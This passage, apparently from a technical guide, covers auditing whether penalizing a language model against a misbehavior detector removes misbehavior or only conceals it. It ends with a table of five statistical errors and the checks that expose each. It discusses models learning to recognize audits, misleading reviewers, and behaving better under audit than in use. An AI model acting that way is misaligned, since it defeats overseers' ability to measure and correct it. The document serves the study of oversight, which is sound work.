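The developer should audit both models on the same scenarios, apply the same sampling rule and hide from reviewers which model wrote each transcript. Both models then face the same mix of situations, and regression to the mean can't explain a difference between them if neither model's results were used to choose the scenarios. But if the penalty taught the model to recognize audits, or to write explanations that mislead reviewers, the penalized model will look better than it is. The comparison also doesn't show how often either model would misbehave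 in ordinary use.

Using detector scores to compare the two models saves labels but is risky. Dobi and colleagues describe such a method for experiments on Pinterest users. They use a labeled sample to learn how risk scores relate to violations, then apply that relation to a much larger number of unlabeled views. Training against a detector may change that relation for the penalized model, so the developer needs new labels for both models.

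One pair of runs is weak evidence about the penalty's general effect, because training results vary by chance. Even if the penalty had no effect, the penalized model would have the lower misbehavior rate in a single pair about half the time, and in all of five independent pairs about 3% of the time. A developer who can't repeat the training can claim only that these two models differ.

### The five errors compared

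All five errors can make concealed misbehavior look removed. Most can also produce false evidence of concealment, so an auditor who corrects only for the first problem may introduce the second.

| Error | False sign of removal | Can it also suggest concealment falsely? | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few incidents | The audit finds few or no incidents by luck. | Yes. One or two misses found by chance can make estimated recall look very low. | Calculate the interval before drawing a conclusion, and label more independent episodes. |
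| Review of flagged outputs only | Misses stay out of sight, so fewer confirmed incidents look like less misbehavior. | Yes, if the auditor adds suspicious unflagged episodes and treats them as a random sample. | Label a random sample of unflagged episodes and weight the results. |
| Regression to the mean | Scenarios chosen for their failures improve on a second run. | Yes. A detector chosen for its high recall in one test tends to do worse in the next. | Rerun the untrained model on the same scenarios, and choose detectors on one set of incidents and measure them on another. |
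| Detectors that fail together | The audit detector also finds little misbehavior. | Not through shared misses, but an audit detector's own false alarms can look like misses by the training detector. | Label a random sample of episodes that neither detector picks out, and confirm the flags by hand. |
| Shifts between training, audit and use | The old recall no longer applies, or the model behaves better in the audit than in use. | Yes. Recall falls if training removes only the easily detected incidents. | Measure recall again for each kind of incident, test samples of real use, and add a comparison run to find the cause. |
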